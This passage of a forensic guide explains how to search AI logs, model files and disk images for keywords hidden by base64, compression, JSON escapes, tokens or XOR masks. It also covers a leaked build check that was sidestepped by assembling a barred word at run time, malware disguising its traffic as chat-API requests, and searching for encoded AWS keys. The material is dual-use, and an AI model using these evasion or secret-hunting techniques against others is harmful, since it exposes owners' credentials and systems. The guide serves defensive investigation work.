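The same applies to conversations with AI models that run on a user's own computer. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examines three programs that run such models and concludes that memory may be the only place to find a prompt that the software didn't log. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested this by putting a unique identifier in each prompt and capturing memory right after the reply. Every run it measured left several readable copies of the prompt. Investigators have to act quickly because closing the program or shutting down the computer can destroy these copies.

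### A barred word in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the readable source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a file included in a published version. The code included a virtual pet, which could be one of 18 species. Two commentators noticed that the species names did not appear as words in the code. The program assembled each name from character codes at run time, so "duck" was stored as 0x64, 0x75, 0x63, 0x6b.

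*What 512,000 Lines of Leaked Code Reveal About the Future of AI* quotes the programmers' explanation: "One species name collides with a model-codename canary in excluded-strings.txt." The species name was "capybara". The file lists strings that must not appear in the finished product, and by this account the build fails if one does. *Easter Eggs & Curiosities* adds that the check runs grep over the build output, so it doesn't catch a name that the program assembles when it runs.

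The check matches only exact strings, so it passed a program that can still display the barred word. The first commentator thinks the character codes were meant to conceal the codename. They may also have been a convenient way to keep a harmless reference to a pet from stopping the build.

This evidence comes from commentators who read the leaked code, and their accounts include no description of the check from Anthropic. Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions*, which summarises a PC World article, supports the claims that the code leaked and that the pet exists, but doesn't cover the word list.

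FLOSS would not help here because Claude Code's program text is JavaScript. A searcher can instead look for the character codes in both hexadecimal (0x63,0x61,0x70,0x79) and decimal (99,97,112,121), since build software often changes how numbers are written.

### How much junk strings prints

Searching for a known word is one use of strings. Investigators also read through the output for anything suspicious, and in a large file the junk makes that difficult. Take a file of 10 billion random bytes, about the size of a model with five billion weights at two bytes each. Of the 256 possible byte values, strings counts 96 as printable, namely 95 ASCII characters and the tab. The chance for any one byte is therefore 0.375. A junk run of at least four characters starts wherever four printable bytes follow an unprintable one, so the expected number of runs is

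10,000,000,000 × 0.625 × 0.375⁴ ≈ 124 million.

With line breaks, that comes to roughly 690 megabytes of output. Raising the minimum to 20 characters cuts it to about 19 runs. (Without the tab, the two figures would be 119 million and 15.)

| Minimum length | Junk runs of any printable characters | Junk runs of base64 characters only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 124 million | 29 million |
| 8 | 2.4 million | 114,000 |
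| 12 | 48,000 | 450 |
| 16 | 960 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.007 |

Only a quarter of byte values are base64 characters, so long runs of them are much rarer. A run of 20 would occur by chance in about one such file in 150, so searching for runs of 20 or more is a good way to list candidates. This search misses short secrets, because the base64 form of 12 bytes or fewer has at most 16 characters ("password" takes 12). An investigator who knows the keyword can avoid this by searching the raw file for its three trimmed base64 strings, with no minimum length.

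Ordinary names can also fit the pattern. "BCryptCloseAlgorithmProvider", a Windows function name in the FLOSS output above, has 28 letters and would decode as base64 without an error, but the result is meaningless.

The -e S option produces far more junk because it accepts 224 of the 256 byte values. With it, the same random file would yield about 730 million runs at the default minimum length and 87 million at a minimum of 20.

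Real model weights are not uniformly random. Many models store them in BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the size of the number, and seven mantissa bits that set its digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that signs and mantissas are spread fairly evenly, but that weights use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents. *ZipServ* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that seven exponents covered more than 95% of the weights in the models it analysed, and *LCT* (2026) found that 9 to 11 covered at least 99%.

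In BF16 weights, every second byte is a high byte, which holds the sign and most of the exponent. For positive weights between about 0.0005 and 0.5, this byte is one of the characters `: ; < = >`, and for negative weights of that size it is above 127. For example, a weight of 0.01 is normally stored as the bytes `24 3C`, which `strings` reads as `$<`.

If half the weights are positive and the low bytes are close to random, 10 billion bytes of weights contain about 200 million junk runs of four or more characters and about 300 runs of 20 or more. A minimum length therefore removes less junk than it does in random data. The base64 pattern works even better than before, because none of those five characters is in the base64 alphabet ("=" is only padding). A run of 20 base64 characters would need ten unusually small or large weights in a row. These estimates apply only to BF16, because weights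 in other number formats have different byte patterns.

### When only a fragment survives

Deleted files and memory captures often contain only part of an encoded string. For base64 this is a small problem, since an investigator who doesn't know where the four-character groups begin can try all four possibilities. The sentence "the password is blue" encodes as dGhlIHBhc3N3b3JkIGlzIGJsdWU=. If the first five characters are missing, the fragment begins HBhc3N3b3Jk:

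| Characters to skip | First group | Decoded bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | HBhc | 1C 18 5C |
| 1 | Bhc3 | 06 17 37 |
| 2 | hc3N | 85 CD CD |
| 3 | c3N3 | 73 73 77, or "ssw" |

Skipping three characters gives "ssword is blue". Searching that output for "password" still fails, so the start of any decoded fragment is worth reading. Hex has only two possible starting positions.

A compressed stream that has lost its end is also manageable, because ordinary software can decompress it up to the break. Losing the start is much worse. Deflate, the method used in ZIP and gzip files, replaces repeated text with references to the previous 32 kilobytes, then writes the result in codes of varying length. Without the start, the software cannot determine where a code begins or what the references point to.

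In *Reconstructing corrupt DEFLATEd files*, Brown (2011) solves the first problem by searching for the next packet, a section of the stream with its own code tables. A packet can begin at any bit, and its header is only three bits long, so nearly every position looks possible. But fewer than 1 in 1,000 positions lead to valid tables, and a check for the packet's end marker rules out 95% of those.

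The references are harder to deal with. Brown removed the first 1,024 bytes from a compressed copy of a 786,775-byte novel. His program restarted at the next packet and recovered 632,988 bytes, so about 154,000 bytes of text were lost outright. More than half of the recovered bytes were still unknown because they were copies of text from the missing part. Brown then filled in about three-quarters of the unknown bytes using common letter sequences and word lists, with training text from the novelist's other books.

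In Brown's tests, more than 90% of such guesses were correct. That is accurate enough to make a damaged document readable, but a word list does little to recover a random password or key. Brown (2013) improved the method for files with damage in the middle, raising the share of bytes it reconstructed by an average of 8.9 percentage points across 21 languages.

*Parallel decompression of gzip-compressed files and random access to DNA sequences* (2019) also identifies the missing earlier text as the difficult part. Software that decompresses several parts of a file at once lacks this text only temporarily. *Rapidgzip* (2023) describes a program that puts markers in place of the unknown bytes and replaces them once it has decompressed the earlier part. An investigator who finds the missing piece elsewhere on a disk can fill in the unknown bytes the same way.

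Brown's method is less likely to work on short logs. A packet usually covers up to 100 or 200 kilobytes of the original text, so a log shorter than that may be compressed into a single packet. If the start of that packet is missing, there is no later packet to restart from.

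## Parsing logs and model files before searching them

Structural parsing works when a file is complete and the investigator knows its format. The format specifies where each field begins and ends and how the software encoded it, so a parser can decode each field without guessing.

The three files that Garfinkel made from one Word document need different amounts of parsing. All of them contain the address user@company.com.

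| File | Where the address is | Steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| .doc | In plain text, at bytes 2,595 and 2,614 | None |
| .docx | In word/document.xml, one of 13 files in the ZIP archive | Decompress 774 bytes into 1,990 bytes of XML |
| PDF | In the first of three compressed streams | Decompress the stream, then join the letters in its drawing commands |

A PDF needs an extra step because it stores text as drawing commands, with the letters in parentheses. One word can be split across several pairs of parentheses, so grep may miss the word even after an investigator decompresses the stream.

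Forensic programs such as EnCase and FTK extract text with Oracle's Outside In, a library that handles more than 500 formats. The library needs a file it can recognise, so it doesn't help with fragments.

### JSON escapes

JSON escapes change only one letter of "contraseña", but they replace every character of a Russian or Chinese word. A lot of AI software writes its logs with Python's JSON module, which escapes all non-ASCII characters by default, according to Python's *json* manual. The Russian word пароль ("password") becomes `\u043f\u0430\u0440\u043e\u043b\u044c`, and the Chinese 密码 becomes `\u5bc6\u7801`. A grep for either word finds nothing in such a log, even if the whole conversation was in Russian or Chinese.

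An investigator can search for the escaped form, but programs differ in whether they write `043f` or `043F`. Emoji and some rare characters take two escapes each, so the key emoji becomes `\ud83d\udd11`.

JSON also changes English text. It puts a backslash before every quotation mark and backslash, so the Windows folder `C:\Users\Public` becomes `C:\\Users\\Public`. Some AI services also send the arguments of a tool call as JSON text inside another JSON string. That doubles the backslashes again, to `C:\\\\Users\\\\Public`, and turns the first letter of the Russian word into `\\u043f`. Parsing the log once removes only the outer layer, so the investigator has to parse the arguments a second time.

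The command-line program jq, run as `jq -r '.. | strings'`, prints every text value in a JSON file with its escapes removed, so that grep can search the text. The output leaves out field names, which need a separate search.

Parsing can also lose data. If an object contains the same name several times, Python's `json` module keeps only the last value, so it reads `{"x": 1, "x": 2, "x": 3}` as a single `x` with the value 3. The `object_pairs_hook` setting recovers all three.

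Damaged files are a more common problem. A program that writes several JSON objects to one file produces invalid JSON, and a crash can cut off the last record in any log. Python reports an error in these cases, but a search script may ignore it and move on to the next file. The script should count the files and lines it failed to parse. Running the raw search as well takes little time and covers whatever the parser dropped.

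### Compressed logs and column stores

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, has saved logs as .eval files by default since version 0.3.46, according to *Log Files*, part of its documentation. These files are ZIP archives, typically an eighth the size of the same log in JSON. Running grep on one fails because the text inside is compressed, as it is in a .docx file. The command `inspect log dump` prints any Inspect log as plain JSON.

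Version 0.3.206 made the files smaller still, partly by storing repeated messages only once. An agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds one message, a log of 100 steps that records every request in full holds 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, only 100 of them distinct. UK AISI reports that the changes made logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller. A keyword in the first message could produce 100 matches in an old log and one in a new log of the same run, so raw match counts aren't comparable across versions.

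Inspect also moves images and other large blocks of content into a separate part of the log, as attachments, and leaves references in their place. Searching only the tool outputs can therefore miss text in an attachment unless the investigator uses `--resolve-attachments`, which is off by default, though a search of the entire dump can still find it.

Several other settings narrow what a search covers:

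| What the investigator reads | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Log headers, which are also what Inspect returns after a set of evaluations | Every conversation |
| Sample summaries | The message history, images, and the ends of long metadata strings |
| Raw requests to the model, with default logging | Most requests after the first few for each model, except those that caused errors |
| Logs made with `--no-log-images` | Images |

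Summaries and headers load much faster than full logs, so a script may well search them instead. Finding no match in a summary is very weak evidence that the conversation contains none.

Even the official software can return nothing for a log that has content. UK AISI's changelog after version 0.3.285 (25 October 2026) includes a fix for truncated logs that "read as empty", which now raise an error. Before the fix, a search could have reported no match in a log that the software had failed to read.

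Preparing data for other kinds of analysis can also remove evidence. Dubois and colleagues recommend organising logs in a structured database before analysing them, which lets an investigator search by model, date or message type. In their example, they kept only complete runs, leaving 1,247 transcripts. That was sensible for measuring how well models solved security challenges, but crashed runs matter as much as the rest when searching for a leaked key.

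Large collections of logs are often stored in columnar formats such as Parquet, which keep all the values of one field together. The software that writes these files usually replaces repeated values with short numbers and then compresses the result. Some compression methods leave the first copy of a string readable and replace later copies with references to it. Grep can then find the first occurrence of a word and miss the rest, so the search appears to have worked. A database program that reads Parquet, such as DuckDB, restores every value before searching.

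### Attachments and token numbers

Inspect stores full base64 copies of images by default. In logs and in requests to AI services, a field beside the base64 of an image or document normally gives the file type. The parser can use this field to find where the encoded text starts and to choose how to process the decoded bytes. A PDF needs another round of parsing, and a screenshot needs text recognition software because its words are stored as pixels.

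Some systems store text as tokens, the numbers that a language model processes. Each token stands for a word, part of a word or a few bytes. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching such records to trace a harmful AI agent to the account that runs it. An investigator plants a canary, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, in a message or web page that the agent will read. The company that hosts the model then searches its logs from around that time for the canary.

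If the company already stores its model inputs as tokens, it can search them directly without converting its logs first. In a test on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, matching the canary's token sequence was about twice as fast as matching its characters. With both methods, the search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions.

Searching for tokens is difficult because the same phrase can have different tokens in different places. Many tokenizers, the programs that convert text to tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so "password" has one token number after a space and another after a quotation mark. The grouping of digits can also depend on what comes before them, as the grouping of bytes does in base64. A tokenizer that divides numbers into groups of three from the left splits 4719 into 471 and 9, but it splits 84719 into 847 and 19, so neither of the original tokens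 appears.

A canary's author can avoid most of this by choosing what surrounds the code. An investigator searching old logs for an ordinary phrase can't choose the surrounding text, so they should convert the tokens back to text before searching, even though character search is slower. This requires the tokenizer of the model that produced the log, because another model's tokenizer assigns different numbers. The software also has to join the bytes of neighbouring tokens before reading them as characters, since one Chinese character can span two tokens.

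### Fields that providers encrypt

Parsing can't recover text that an AI company has encrypted with its own key. The main example is the reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Three large providers return it in encrypted form so that a customer's program can send it back and the model can continue from it:

- In Claude's responses, a field called `signature` holds the full reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. A second kind of block, `redacted_thinking`, holds reasoning that the company withholds for safety, in a field called `data`.
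- OpenAI offers `encrypted_content`, an encrypted version of the model's reasoning tokens.
- Gemini's responses can include a `thoughtSignature`, which Google's *Thought Signatures* describes as an encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process.

These fields can look like base64, and an investigator who doesn't recognise them may waste time trying to decode them. A parser can identify them by name, so the investigator can list them as unread.

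Claude's responses also have a `thinking` field for readable text, but on the newest models it is empty by default. A customer can ask for a summary there, but no setting returns the original reasoning. A different model writes the summary, so a word that Claude used in its reasoning may not appear in the summary. A keyword search of the summary is therefore a weak test of what the reasoning contained.

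The output token count shows roughly how much text is missing, because Anthropic charges for all the reasoning, including what it doesn't return. If a log shows an answer of about 50 tokens, no tool calls, and a charge for 5,000 output tokens, nearly all of the model's output is unreadable.

### Where model files keep their text

An investigator can avoid most of the junk in a model file by searching only its text, which the common formats keep in known places:

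| Format | Where the text is | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| safetensors | In a JSON header at the start, with the names of the weight blocks and sometimes free-text notes | Read the header's length from the first eight bytes, then parse that many bytes as JSON |
| GGUF | In a list of named values at the start, including the model's name, chat template and vocabulary | Use a GGUF reader, which follows the length recorded before each string |
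| Pickle | Anywhere among the instructions that rebuild Python objects | List the instructions with Python's pickletools, without running them |

If a safetensors file begins with the bytes B0 2E 00 00 00 00 00 00, for example, its header is 11,952 bytes long (the low byte comes first). The file may continue for several gigabytes, but a search of the header covers its tensor names and notes. The vocabulary and chat template also need searching, and they are usually in separate files in the same folder. A chat template arranges the messages before the model processes them and sometimes contains a default system prompt.

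The vocabulary is a common source of false matches. It lists every token the model can use, often more than 100,000, and probably includes common words such as "password". A match there doesn't show that anyone wrote a password into the file or that the model learned one. GGUF files contain the whole vocabulary, so almost any search for a common English word will match. The simplest solution is to search the vocabulary separately from the other fields.

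A search of the vocabulary can also miss words in other languages. Many tokenizers represent each byte above 127 as a separate accented letter or symbol, so пароль begins with "Ð¿Ð°" there and a search for the Russian spelling fails.

Pickle files need more care because loading one can run code that it contains. They can also hold almost anything that was in a program's memory. *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* (Baragilly, Topham and colleagues, 2026) describes two pickle files that contained patient data. Both came from a secure research system in Birmingham, England, where researchers analyse health records and ask permission to take out their results. Staff stopped the patient data from leaving both times, and the paper recreates the files with invented patients.

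In the first case, a researcher had asked to export figures on a model's performance, but the pickle file also contained the table of patient data used to train it. Staff found this quickly because the object's type showed that it was a table. The second file, a list containing a dictionary that contained a support vector machine, was harder to check. This kind of model keeps some of its training examples, so the file included data about individual patients.

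A keyword search would not have found those patients, because the software had standardised each measurement by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. With an average age of 56.5 and a standard deviation of 22.5, a patient aged 67 becomes (67 − 56.5) ÷ 22.5, or about 0.467, which the file stores as binary. The researcher had also asked to export the population figures needed to reverse the calculation. To find the patients, the person checking the file had to know that support vector machines keep training examples, and then look in the right property.

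### A spreadsheet inside a web page

Baragilly and colleagues' third case involved a report in HTML, the format of web pages. It looked like an ordinary text file, but the software that made it had embedded Excel spreadsheets. To read them, an investigator has to go through four layers:

1. Parse the HTML and find the attribute that holds the embedded data, along with the label that gives its type.
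2. Decode the base64, which produces an .xlsx file.
3. Decompress the .xlsx file, which is a ZIP archive of XML files.
4. Read the XML as a spreadsheet. Excel usually keeps the text in one shared list and puts only a position number in each cell, so the investigator has to match the two.

Searching the HTML for the base64 forms of a keyword would fail, because the spreadsheet's text was compressed before it was encoded. Decoding the base64 alone would give only the compressed archive. If the HTML label is missing, the first bytes of the decoded data can identify the format. A ZIP file normally starts with 50 4B 03 04, so its base64 starts with UEsDB.

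The risk in this report came from table cells that counted very few patients, sometimes only one, because a count that low can help someone identify a person. The rules for releasing such data require researchers to hide low counts. Once the file is parsed, a program can check every cell in a column of patient counts and flag those below the limit. A keyword search could not have found these cells, since the number 1 appears all over a spreadsheet.

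A parser should go through every field in a file, including those that the file's usual viewer ignores. Baragilly and colleagues also put invented patient records into a Jupyter notebook, a JSON file that combines code, text and results. The notebook looked normal in a code editor, which didn't display the added records, but a text editor showed them plainly.

### Malware that sent a malformed chat request

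Parsing can reveal a problem before anyone decodes the content. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects internet traffic, found malware that sent its messages to a web address ending in /v1/chat/completions. OpenAI introduced that ending for requests to its chat models, and many other companies have copied it. In a list of web addresses, the malware's traffic would have looked like traffic from an ordinary AI application.

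A normal request specifies a model, includes a list of messages, and has an authorization header with the customer's key. The malware's request had none of these, only a string that looked like base64. Akamai compared it with traffic to 151 such endpoints among its customers. All of that traffic resembled the standard structure, although some of it used "query" instead of "messages".

After decoding the base64, Akamai's researchers had to reverse an XOR mask with the hexadecimal key BB to read the text, which appeared to be the malware's first report on the infected computer. The replies also used base64 and XOR, and their instructions gave the attacker full remote control.

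A search for known words in base64 would have missed these messages, because with that mask "password" becomes y9rIyMzUyd8=. An analyst could see the missing fields without knowing the key, the encoding or any word in the message. Akamai recommends checking requests to AI services for missing or malformed fields, and for destinations the organisation doesn't normally use.

An auditor can apply the same check to stored logs. For example, the command `inspect log schema` prints the structure that an Inspect log should have, and a program can flag every record that departs from it. Some flagged records will be harmless, such as those from an older version of the software. But if the malware had put its string inside a valid list of messages, the request would have passed the check, and an investigator would have had to notice the string itself.

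## Decoding everything that might be encoded

A parser works only on formats it recognises, so it returns a base64 string in a chat message still encoded. To search such strings, an investigator can run a decoding pass, in which a program decodes every region that might be encoded and searches the results. *Digital media triage with bulk data analysis and bulk_extractor* (Garfinkel, 2013) calls this approach "optimistic" because the program tries to decode data without first identifying the file it came from.

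### The steps of a decoding pass

Programs differ in the details, but the basic procedure is a loop:

1. Find candidate regions, such as a run of base64 characters, an even number of hex digits, or the bytes 1F 8B, which begin a gzip file.
2. Try every decoder that fits the region.
3. Keep the output if it is plausible, for example if it is readable text or starts like a known type of file.
4. Search the output for the keyword.
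5. Treat the output as new data and go back to step 1.
6. Stop when nothing new is left to decode, or at a set limit on depth or size.

Suppose a log contains the string Y0dGemMzZHZjbVE9. A search for "password" doesn't match it, and neither do the three trimmed base64 strings for the word, because someone encoded the word twice. A decoding pass that accepts runs of eight or more base64 characters processes it like this:

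| Round | Input | Output of the base64 decoder | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y0dGemMzZHZjbVE9 | cGFzc3dvcmQ= | Finds no keyword, but sees another base64 string |
| 2 | cGFzc3dvcmQ= | password | Reports a match |
| 3 | password | A5 AB 2C C2 8A DD | Discards the output |

The program runs a third round because "password" is eight characters from the base64 alphabet and so could itself be base64. The output isn't valid text (no UTF-8 character begins with the byte A5), so the loop ends. With a limit of one round, the program would have stopped at cGFzc3dvcmQ= and reported nothing. Searching each output for the trimmed base64 strings as well as the plain word would have found the word one round earlier.

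### Ordinary words that decode by accident

Some ordinary words produce readable characters when decoded as base64. For example, `file` becomes `~)^`, `disk` becomes `v+$` and `city` becomes `r+r`. If letters were random, about 1 in 36 four-letter strings would decode entirely to printable ASCII, compared with 1 in 1,300 eight-letter strings and 1 in 47,000 twelve-letter strings. Letters in real words aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why setting a minimum length helps so much.

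A strict plausibility test rejects some real content that looks like junk after one round of decoding. A compressed file inside base64 decodes to mostly unprintable bytes, and text in UTF-16 or under an XOR mask can also fail the test. It is safer to search every output for the keyword and use the test only to choose what to show a person. An eight-letter word is very unlikely to appear in junk by chance.

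Some decoders can also trap the program in a loop, because applying them twice restores the original data. Flipping every bit and ROT13 both have this property. The program can avoid such loops by keeping a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of data it processes and skipping any piece it has already processed.

### How bulk_extractor divides up the work

Garfinkel's program bulk_extractor runs a decoding pass over disk images, memory captures or folders of files. It divides the data into 16 MiB pages, about 60,000 for a one-terabyte drive, and processes several at once on different processor cores.

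A word can start on one page and end on the next, so the program adds a margin to each page, containing a copy of the first part of the next page. If "password" starts four bytes before the end of a page, the program reads into the margin and reports the whole word. It ignores anything that starts in the margin, since it will find that on the next page. The forensic analysts Garfinkel interviewed generally didn't know that their own tools might discard items that cross a page boundary, and they called it unacceptable when they found out.

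bulk_extractor passes each page to a set of scanners, modules that each look for one kind of data. Basic scanners record what they find, such as e-mail addresses or phone numbers. Recursive scanners decode data and return the result, which the other scanners then process like a new page. For example, the gzip scanner looks for gzip streams at every position on the page, so it can decompress part of a deleted file if the start of the compressed stream survives.

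The program looks for e-mail addresses, web addresses and similar items by default. Investigators can add their own keyword or pattern with the `-f` option, and the program searches for it in both the decoded data and the original bytes.

Garfinkel tested an early version of bulk_extractor on 30 sample documents, each with a different e-mail address in it. It found 28 of the addresses, while neither strings and grep nor EnCase 6.2.1 found more than ten. The two that bulk_extractor missed were in PDFs made by Microsoft Word, which had split each address into pieces. Garfinkel wrote both the test and bulk_extractor, and that version of EnCase is now very old, but bulk_extractor found more mostly because it decompressed compressed data and the other two methods didn't.

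All this decoding took little extra time. On a 42 GB disk image, bulk_extractor took 44 minutes, strings and grep took 42 minutes, and EnCase took just over seven hours. With one thread, bulk_extractor took 274 minutes, so its speed depends on having several cores.

### Forensic paths

A match in decoded data doesn't appear in readable form anywhere on the disk, so bulk_extractor records its location as a forensic path, which combines byte positions with the decoding steps between them. One of Garfinkel's examples is 3772517888-GZIP-28322, the path of a phone number on a saved web page. To find the number, an investigator goes to byte 3,772,517,888 of the disk image, decompresses the gzip stream that starts there, and counts 28,322 bytes into the result.

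Paths get longer as the layers increase:

| Forensic path | What it leads to |
|---|---|
| 42716701-BASE64-60 | An e-mail address 60 bytes into decoded base64 text |
| 946315592-GZIP-6400-GZIP-1600 | An e-mail address in a gzip stream inside another gzip stream |
| 11547112759-ZIP-2184645-ZIP-1320-ZIP-0 | A photograph under three layers of ZIP compression |

Another set of paths contains the steps HIBER and GZIP. A browser had received compressed data from Facebook, and Windows compressed it again when saving the computer's memory to disk before hibernating. The program undid both layers of compression and listed the e-mail addresses inside, but it did not decode the JSON escapes. In JSON, `\u003e` can stand for ">", so the program listed some addresses twice, once correctly and once with "u003e" at the front. An investigator who counted the distinct addresses in that list would get too many.

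The option `-p` prints the data at a given forensic path, so a second person can check a match. Garfinkel and Stewart (2022), in *Sharpening Your Tools*, found that this function had apparently never worked for ZIP data, although the program's graphical viewer had used it for more than ten years. No users had reported the problem. The old version gave the position of the header in front of the compressed data, but the decompressor needs the position of the data itself.

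In the example, the old path began at byte 456,536 and the corrected one begins at byte 456,596. The e-mail address was the same in both versions, so only its recorded location was wrong. Still, anyone who records a path should also record the version of the program, and should test the path before putting it in a report.

### Limits on depth and size

A decoding pass needs limits because a small file can expand enormously. Deflate compression can shrink a long run of zeros about a thousandfold, so one megabyte can expand to roughly a gigabyte, and compressed files can be nested. A decompression bomb is a file made to expand this way. Garfinkel describes three defences: decompressing only part of a very large stream, stopping after a set number of layers, and decompressing identical regions only once.

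The default depth limit was five layers in 2013. It is twelve in version 2.1.0, according to the program's help text as published by Kali Linux, a collection of security tools. Most investigations probably need fewer than twelve. The deepest path above has three layers, and each layer of base64 makes the text a third longer, so twelve layers would make it more than 30 times as long.

The size limits matter more for model logs. Version 2.1.0 decompresses at most 256 MiB from one gzip or ZIP stream by default, and the page size can reduce that amount further. For example, if gzip has reduced a one-gigabyte log to 125 MB, a page and its margin together hold 20 MiB, about a sixth of the compressed file, so the program can reach at most the first sixth of the text. Later pages don't contain the start of the stream, so the program can't decompress them.

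Garfinkel recommends a margin larger than the largest archive an investigator expects to find. If a log file is intact, it is simpler to decompress it with gzip and then run the decoding pass on the text.

Because the program skips identical regions, it may report a match in only one copy of a compressed file that an agent saved 50 times. The number of matches in decoded data is therefore a poor measure of how often something occurred.

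### What the default settings leave out

Garfinkel measured how bulk_extractor 1.5 divided its processing time on one drive:

| Work | Share of processing time |
|---|---|
| Looking for e-mail and web addresses in the original data | 23.0% |
| Finding and decompressing ZIP data | 15.0% |
| Running the other main scanners on the decompressed ZIP data | about 13% |
| Finding and decoding base64 | 1.6% |
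| Decompressing Windows hibernation data | 1.3% |
| Finding and decompressing gzip data | 0.6% |

Including Base64 added little time. ZIP took more than a quarter of the total time, and about half of that went to searching the output, which came in 42,060 separate pieces. The time would be divided differently on a drive with few compressed files.

The program has scanners for hex (called base16) and XOR masks, but both are still off by default as of version 2.1.0, so a default run can miss a hex-encoded password. To turn them on, the investigator has to add `-e base16` and `-e xor` to the command.

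Version 2 also turned off some other scanners, including the one for Windows hibernation files. Garfinkel and Stewart disabled it because they had no test data to show that it worked correctly, and because Windows may have changed its compression method since. The release notes in bulk_extractor's *Releases* (2024) include a request for help with several formats that the program can't decompress at all, including 7-Zip, xz and bzip2, and a warning that it doesn't reliably decompress every RAR file.

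A decoder that is turned on can fail too. The base64 scanner in version 1.4 was faulty. On a two-terabyte test drive, it found one e-mail address in base64 text, while version 1.5 found 4,760. On a smaller test image, version 1.4 found none and version 1.5 found 11. To an investigator using version 1.4, the scanner would have seemed to run normally, and its results would have looked like those from a drive without base64 text.

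### Encoded addresses on second-hand drives

Running a decoding pass is worthwhile only if real data contains encoded text that simpler methods miss. Garfinkel (2014), in *The Prevalence of Encoded Digital Trace Evidence in the Nonfile Space*, tested this on 961 second-hand storage devices. He sorted the e-mail addresses on them by whether they were plain or encoded, and whether they were in a file or elsewhere on the device, such as in the remains of deleted data. On 474 devices, or 49%, he found encoded addresses that weren't in any file. The encodings were base64, gzip, ZIP, PDF and the Windows hibernation format.

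Ordinary forensic software is most likely to miss these addresses. Garfinkel assumed that such software would find every address inside a recoverable file and every plain address outside one. It actually finds fewer, so the study probably understates how many addresses the software misses.

The result counts devices, so a device with one encoded address counts the same as a device with thousands. Many of the addresses may also have been unrelated to the device's owner. Most of the e-mail addresses Garfinkel looked at in base64 text came from attachments and from security certificates, which are files that companies distribute with their software.

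His earlier study gives a better idea of how many addresses only decompression finds. Garfinkel took 431 used drives whose age he could estimate and removed every address that appeared on more than one drive, which excludes most addresses that come with software. The yearly figures add up to about 19.6 million addresses. Roughly 29,000 of them, or 0.15%, appeared only in a single gzip or ZIP stream. Decompression added very little to the total, but the address that matters in a particular case could be one that only decompression finds.

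Both studies used old drives, and newer drives may give different results. Garfinkel and Stewart expect scans of raw devices to find less in future, because computers increasingly encrypt or compress whole drives and because solid-state drives erase deleted data. They suggest that scanning the files on a running system may become more productive. Model logs are usually ordinary files, and bulk_extractor can process a folder of them with the option `-R`.

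### XOR masks on second-hand drives

In *A Survey of XOR as a Digital Obfuscation Technique* (2014), Zarate, Garfinkel and colleagues looked for data that had been XORed with the key 255, which flips every bit. They added a scanner to bulk_extractor that applied this XOR before and after every other decoding step, and ran it on images of 2,411 used storage devices from around the world. They found XORed data on 698 of them, or 29%.

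False positives were a much bigger problem than usual. If random data produced 100 false matches on a drive, they would hardly matter among 10,000 real addresses in plain text, but they would far outnumber ten real addresses in masked text. Zarate and colleagues therefore counted only items whose structure the software could check, namely web addresses, Windows programs, ZIP files and the headers of JPEG photographs. They also removed results that didn't look genuine to them. They then checked random samples of 500 items of each type by hand on two test images, and found that for each type, either nearly all the items were real or nearly all were false.

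The final count was 324,144 items, most of them web addresses. About 90% were outside any identifiable file, so the researchers often couldn't tell which program had masked them. Where they could, the reason was often harmless:

- Norton's antivirus software masked its logs, its list of harmful web addresses and the malware it had quarantined.
- A video program used the name and e-mail address of one of its developers, in masked form, as a decryption key.
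- Several games masked their background pictures, probably to make them harder to copy.
- The disc-burning program Nero contained a masked copy of its own web address.

Some malware also masked the addresses it contacted. But a masked harmful address could just as well come from Norton's list, so finding one doesn't show that a computer was infected.

The most serious case was a drive with the remains of masked ZIP files that contained 802 documents, including personal e-mails and employees' government identification numbers. Someone may have been stealing the documents, though the researchers mention that the owner might have been protecting them. The researchers couldn't find the tool that had masked the files.

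The 29% is not an estimate of how many people hide data, because ordinary software did so much of the masking. It also leaves out masking with any other key, including the 254 other one-byte keys that change the data, which the study didn't test. The collection included no drives known to have belonged to criminals.

The scanner increased processing time by 53% on one test image and 70% on another because it doubled the work at every layer. For instance, a compressed region in a PDF went through the other scanners four times. Zarate and colleagues recommend leaving the scanner off for general use and turning it on for malware investigations.

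Testing every key this way would be slow. The first image took just under nine minutes without the scanner and about four and a half minutes more with it. At that rate, 255 keys would add nearly 20 hours. If the investigator knows the keyword, searching for its 255 masked forms, each of which is a fixed string of bytes, is much faster. The investigator must first undo any base64 or compression.

### Scanners for leaked keys

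Companies routinely run decoding passes on program code to find passwords and access keys. Leon's *Secret Scanning Encoded and Archived Data* describes four decoders in TruffleHog, a free scanner for this purpose. They handle UTF-8, UTF-16, base64 and the numeric escapes common in JSON. The base64 decoder finds and decodes every part of the text that looks like base64. If the result is valid text, TruffleHog searches it for more than 800 kinds of secret.

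False decodings are less of a problem when searching for secrets than for ordinary words, because many secrets have a fixed form. Access keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, typically start with AKIA, which becomes QUtJQ in base64. Leon searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for QUtJQ and got more than 4,000 results. Most weren't valid keys, but many were live. At the time, GitHub blocked users from publishing plain AWS keys, but not keys in base64.

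That search finds only keys at the start of a three-byte group. For keys at offsets 1 and 2, the strings to search for are FLSU and BS0lB, respectively. In Leon's own sample, 20 characters precede the key and put it at offset 2, so the encoded text contains BS0lB and a search for QUtJQ would miss it. TruffleHog avoids this problem by decoding the whole string before searching.

TruffleHog and bulk_extractor cover different formats:

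| Form of the data | bulk_extractor 2.1 | TruffleHog, as Leon describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Yes | Yes |
| Hex | Off by default | No decoder listed |
| XOR mask | Off by default, one key at a time | No decoder listed |
| JSON escapes | No decoder listed | Yes |
| ZIP and gzip | Yes | Yes |
| 7-Zip, xz and bzip2 | No | Yes |

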